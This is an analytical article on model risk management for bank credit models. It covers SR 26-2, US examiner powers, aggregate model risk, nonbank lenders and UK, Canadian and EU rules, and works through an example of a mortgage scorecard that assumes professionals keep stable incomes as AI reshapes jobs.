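In this example, the 0.4% PD comes from a 4% chance of losing income, an 8% default rate among those who lose it and a 0.08% default rate among the rest. Suppose payroll deposits show that 7% of professionals now lose their salaries each year. If those who lose their salaries still default at the 8% rate, the PD rises to about 0.63%. If the bank loses 20% of the balance on each default, its expected losses rise by a little under $6 million a year.

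That is enough evidence for an overlay on reserves, but not for a new scorecard, because no defaults have yet confirmed it. The stronger the evidence, the more the bank can reasonably change:

| What the bank sees | A reasonable response |
|---|---|
| News of layoffs, but no change in payroll deposits | Closer monitoring |
| Lost salaries rise from 4% to 7% of professionals | Overlay on reserves |
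| Defaults triple among all kinds of borrowers | Recalibration |
| Defaults triple among professionals only | Re-estimated coefficients or a new model |

These responses are suggestions, and nothing in the agencies' text is as specific. Under SR 26-2, a bank sets its own performance thresholds and considers adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping a model that misses them. The FDIC's examination module *Model Risk Management* (October 2025) was more concrete about what a bank's policies might contain, including accuracy targets and the action required if performance deteriorates, but it also left the bank to set the numbers.

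A bank that sets one threshold for its whole portfolio can miss a rise in defaults among professionals. Suppose the bank also has 40,000 mortgages to other workers, with a PD of 0.8%, and acts only if total defaults exceed the forecast by 20%. The forecast is 480 defaults a year, of which 160 are by professionals. If the professionals' default rate rises by half, to 0.6%, there are 560 defaults, 17% above the forecast, and the bank does nothing. It would have acted if it had applied the 20% threshold to professionals alone. The guidance doesn't require the bank to separate borrowers by occupation, and many banks don't update borrowers' occupations after making a loan.

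Banks also have to decide when to retrain their models. FinRegLab reports that banks use underwriting models that stay fixed until developers update them, and avoid models that keep learning as they operate. Validators can therefore check each new version, but an old version stays in use until someone in the bank justifies replacing it. Machine learning can speed up the update, but developers still need enough repayment data from after a shock.

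### When an examiner can insist on changes

If the bank ignores the problem, how much an examiner can do depends on how much harm is likely. *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (OCC and FDIC, 2026), a rule that took effect on November 2, gives the agencies' first definition of an unsafe or unsound practice. The practice must depart from generally accepted standards of prudence, and it must have materially harmed the bank's finances already, or be likely to do so or to pose a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. Some courts had used a 1966 standard based only on the "possible consequences" of a practice.

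The standard is lower for a "matter requiring attention", a formal finding that the bank has to correct. Examiners can issue one for harm that "could reasonably" be expected under current or foreseeable conditions, for harm that has already occurred, or for a violation of banking law. Weaker concerns become supervisory observations. *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell, explains that a bank doesn't need to prepare an action plan for an observation or report it to its board.

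The mortgage example would probably fall into this weakest category. If the professionals' PD tripled to 1.2%, the bank would lose about $19 million more a year than it expected. For a bank with $3 billion of capital, that is a loss of about 0.6%, which is hardly a material harm. The harm would more likely be material if falling house prices also raised the loss on each default, or if the same mistake affected the bank's other loans. At the largest banks, the agencies may judge harm within a single business line.

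Examiners can still put pressure on banks because, as Crowell points out, they can consider observations when they rate a bank's management. The Fed did not join the rule but follows a similar approach through guidance, which it could change more easily than a rule. State supervisors have not changed their approach, so a state examiner could issue a formal finding where a federal one would only make an observation.

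### One assumption in several models

The harm could extend beyond one scorecard, because the bank's other models may also assume that professionals keep their incomes. One model approves the mortgage, another sets reserves, a third estimates the probability of default for capital, and a fourth predicts which late borrowers will catch up. If each had a 10% chance of being badly wrong about professionals and the errors were independent, the chance that all four were wrong would be one in 10,000. If they all relied on the same assumption about income, the chance could be close to one in ten.

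Aggregate risk in SR 26-2 includes the risk from models that rely on the same assumptions, data or methods. SR 11-7 also called for banks to manage model risk in the aggregate. The usual check of comparing one model with another is little help if developers fitted both to loans from the same years, when jobs were secure.

A bank could mark which models in its inventory depend on professionals having stable incomes. It could then test all of those models against the same scenario, in which, say, 5% of professionals lose their incomes in a year and take twice as long as usual to find work. Central banks' scenarios could supply the economic background, but the bank would have to add the detail about occupations itself.

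This kind of review covers only the individual bank. Many lenders may rely on the same credit score, but one bank's inventory would not show how many. Critics of the new rule on unsafe practices complained that it left out risks to the whole financial system. The OCC and FDIC replied that such risks were not the focus of these powers, but that they expected the system to benefit if each bank concentrated on its largest financial risks.

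### Lenders outside the guidance

SR 26-2 applies to organizations that the three bank agencies supervise. It does not cover independent mortgage companies such as Rocket Mortgage, which now make more than half of US mortgages. It also does not cover finance companies and online lenders that have no bank charter or bank parent. Credit unions have their own federal supervisor, the National Credit Union Administration, which did not join the guidance.

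Nonbank lenders must still follow consumer protection and fair-lending law. Many also sell their mortgages to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and must meet the two companies' rules. States can act under their own laws, as Massachusetts did with Earnest. But none of this gives a nonbank lender the same reason a bank has to check whether its default model relies on an outdated view of professional jobs. An independent mortgage company that sells its loans within weeks has less to lose if its model is wrong.

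The guidance covers some nonbank models indirectly. If a bank makes loans through a platform such as Upstart, the platform's model is a vendor product, so the bank should understand how it works and monitor its results. Investment funds that buy loans from the same platform have no such guidance to follow.

State regulators may fill part of the gap, since they license many nonbank lenders and also supervise banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the state regulators' umbrella group has published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners can use for AI. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, many of them below the $30 billion mark. The playbook covers banks' use of AI, so examiners could again miss an old scorecard that has become less accurate because of AI's effect on the labor market.

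### Britain, Canada and the European Union

Other supervisors ask similar questions about models, but they differ in which lenders they cover and how firmly they ask.

| Text | Lenders or systems covered | Legal force | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| US SR 26-2 | Mainly banks above $30 billion | Guidance, with no criticism for departing from it | April 17, 2026 |
| UK SS1/23 | Banks with approval to use their own models for capital | Supervisory expectation | May 17, 2024 |
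| Canada E-23 | All federally regulated financial institutions | Supervisory expectation | May 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, rules on credit scoring | AI that assesses individuals' credit, whoever the lender is | Binding law | December 2, 2027 |

SS1/23 comes from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. The board should, among other duties, set the bank's appetite for model risk, and the bank should make a named senior manager responsible for the overall framework. SS1/23 covers overlays in more detail than the US guidance does. Banks should document why they made an adjustment and set triggers for a review if it stays in place for long. In the mortgage example, a British bank would therefore have to plan for its $6 million overlay becoming permanent, which would be a sign that the scorecard itself needs work.

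Canada's bank supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published the new version of E-23 in September 2025 and gave institutions until May 2027 to prepare. E-23's definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine learning, and it also covers methods based on judgment. E-23 has no size threshold like the American one, although a small lender can do less than a large one. It does not apply to lenders that only the provinces regulate.

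The EU AI Act classifies AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness as high-risk because a wrong decision can harm the applicant, not because it can cost the lender money. Among other duties, developers must manage risks, allow for human oversight and use training data that are relevant and sufficiently representative. A scorecard trained only on years when professionals had secure jobs might eventually fail the data requirement, though the Act doesn't say how old data can be.

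The EU AI Act's rules for credit scoring were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Parliament adopted a delay in June. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that they will now apply from December 2, 2027, with the duties on risk management, data and oversight unchanged. Banks welcomed the extra time, according to *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026). Raposo (2026) considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU only bought itself time.

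The Act could have less effect on old scorecards for two reasons. Guidelines from the European Commission in 2025 put some uses of logistic regression outside the definition of AI, so it is unclear whether a traditional scorecard counts as AI. The Act as adopted in 2024 also exempts most high-risk systems already in use when the rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. A lender that wanted to avoid the new duties would have a reason not to redesign an aging model.

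For large European banks, the capital rules may matter more. A bank that uses its own PDs to calculate capital must review them whenever new information emerges, and at least once a year. This legal duty resembles the annual review that the US agencies have dropped.

### Does flexibility weaken challenge?

Supporters of the US changes argue that too much effort went into paperwork under the old system. The law firm Davis Polk writes that many people found SR 11-7 overly prescriptive yet unclear in key areas, and that examiners long treated it as if it were law. One commenter on the unsafe-practices rule asserted that a large share of supervisory findings concerned nonfinancial risks and that bank employees were spending more and more time on examiners' demands.

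Suppose a bank has 400 models and its validators have 2,000 working days a year. If every model gets the same annual review, each gets five days. If the validators instead spend one day on each of 340 minor models, they have almost 28 days for each of the 60 major ones. A validator could seriously analyze professional borrowers in 28 days, but probably not in five.

Flexible guidance also helps a bank act quickly. Under SR 26-2, an urgent business need may justify using a model before validation is complete, as long as the bank pays more attention to the model's limits. A bank that saw professionals losing their salaries could start using a recalibrated scorecard within weeks and finish validating it later.

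The opposing argument is that the new guidance weakens validators in disagreements inside the bank. Suppose a validator wants to remove the points a model gives for professional occupations, and the mortgage managers expect this to cost them $5 million a year in lost business. Under the old guidance, the validator could warn that examiners might criticize the bank. Now the managers can reply that examiners won't criticize it for departing from the guidance, and that no material harm is likely. A validator needs standing in the bank to provide effective challenge, and some of that standing used to come from the supervisor.

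Opponents of the new rule also argued that weak policies and procedures can be an early sign of financial trouble. The OCC and FDIC answered that the commenters hadn't demonstrated this link and that it didn't match the agencies' own experience. In October, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap the higher bar for criticizing banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. The appeal concerned new risks from AI, such as cyberattacks, not borrowers' jobs.

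The agencies' focus on likely financial harm seems reasonable for most models, but it suits this risk less well because the harm is hard to demonstrate until borrowers default. By the time an examiner could show that material losses were likely, a bank with a two-year performance window might have made two more years of loans on the old terms. The guidance still lets a bank look for the problem early, but whether it does now depends more on the bank's own managers.

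Patrick Harker, a former president of the Philadelphia Fed, is more optimistic. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026), he argues that examiners can already use some of their existing tools to make sure banks' AI systems operate safely. The older guidance was in force throughout the pandemic, yet banks' loss forecasts were far off, and it could not have given them data on a shock that had never happened. The new guidance is less than eight months old, and there is no public evidence yet on whether banks' validators are winning fewer arguments than before.
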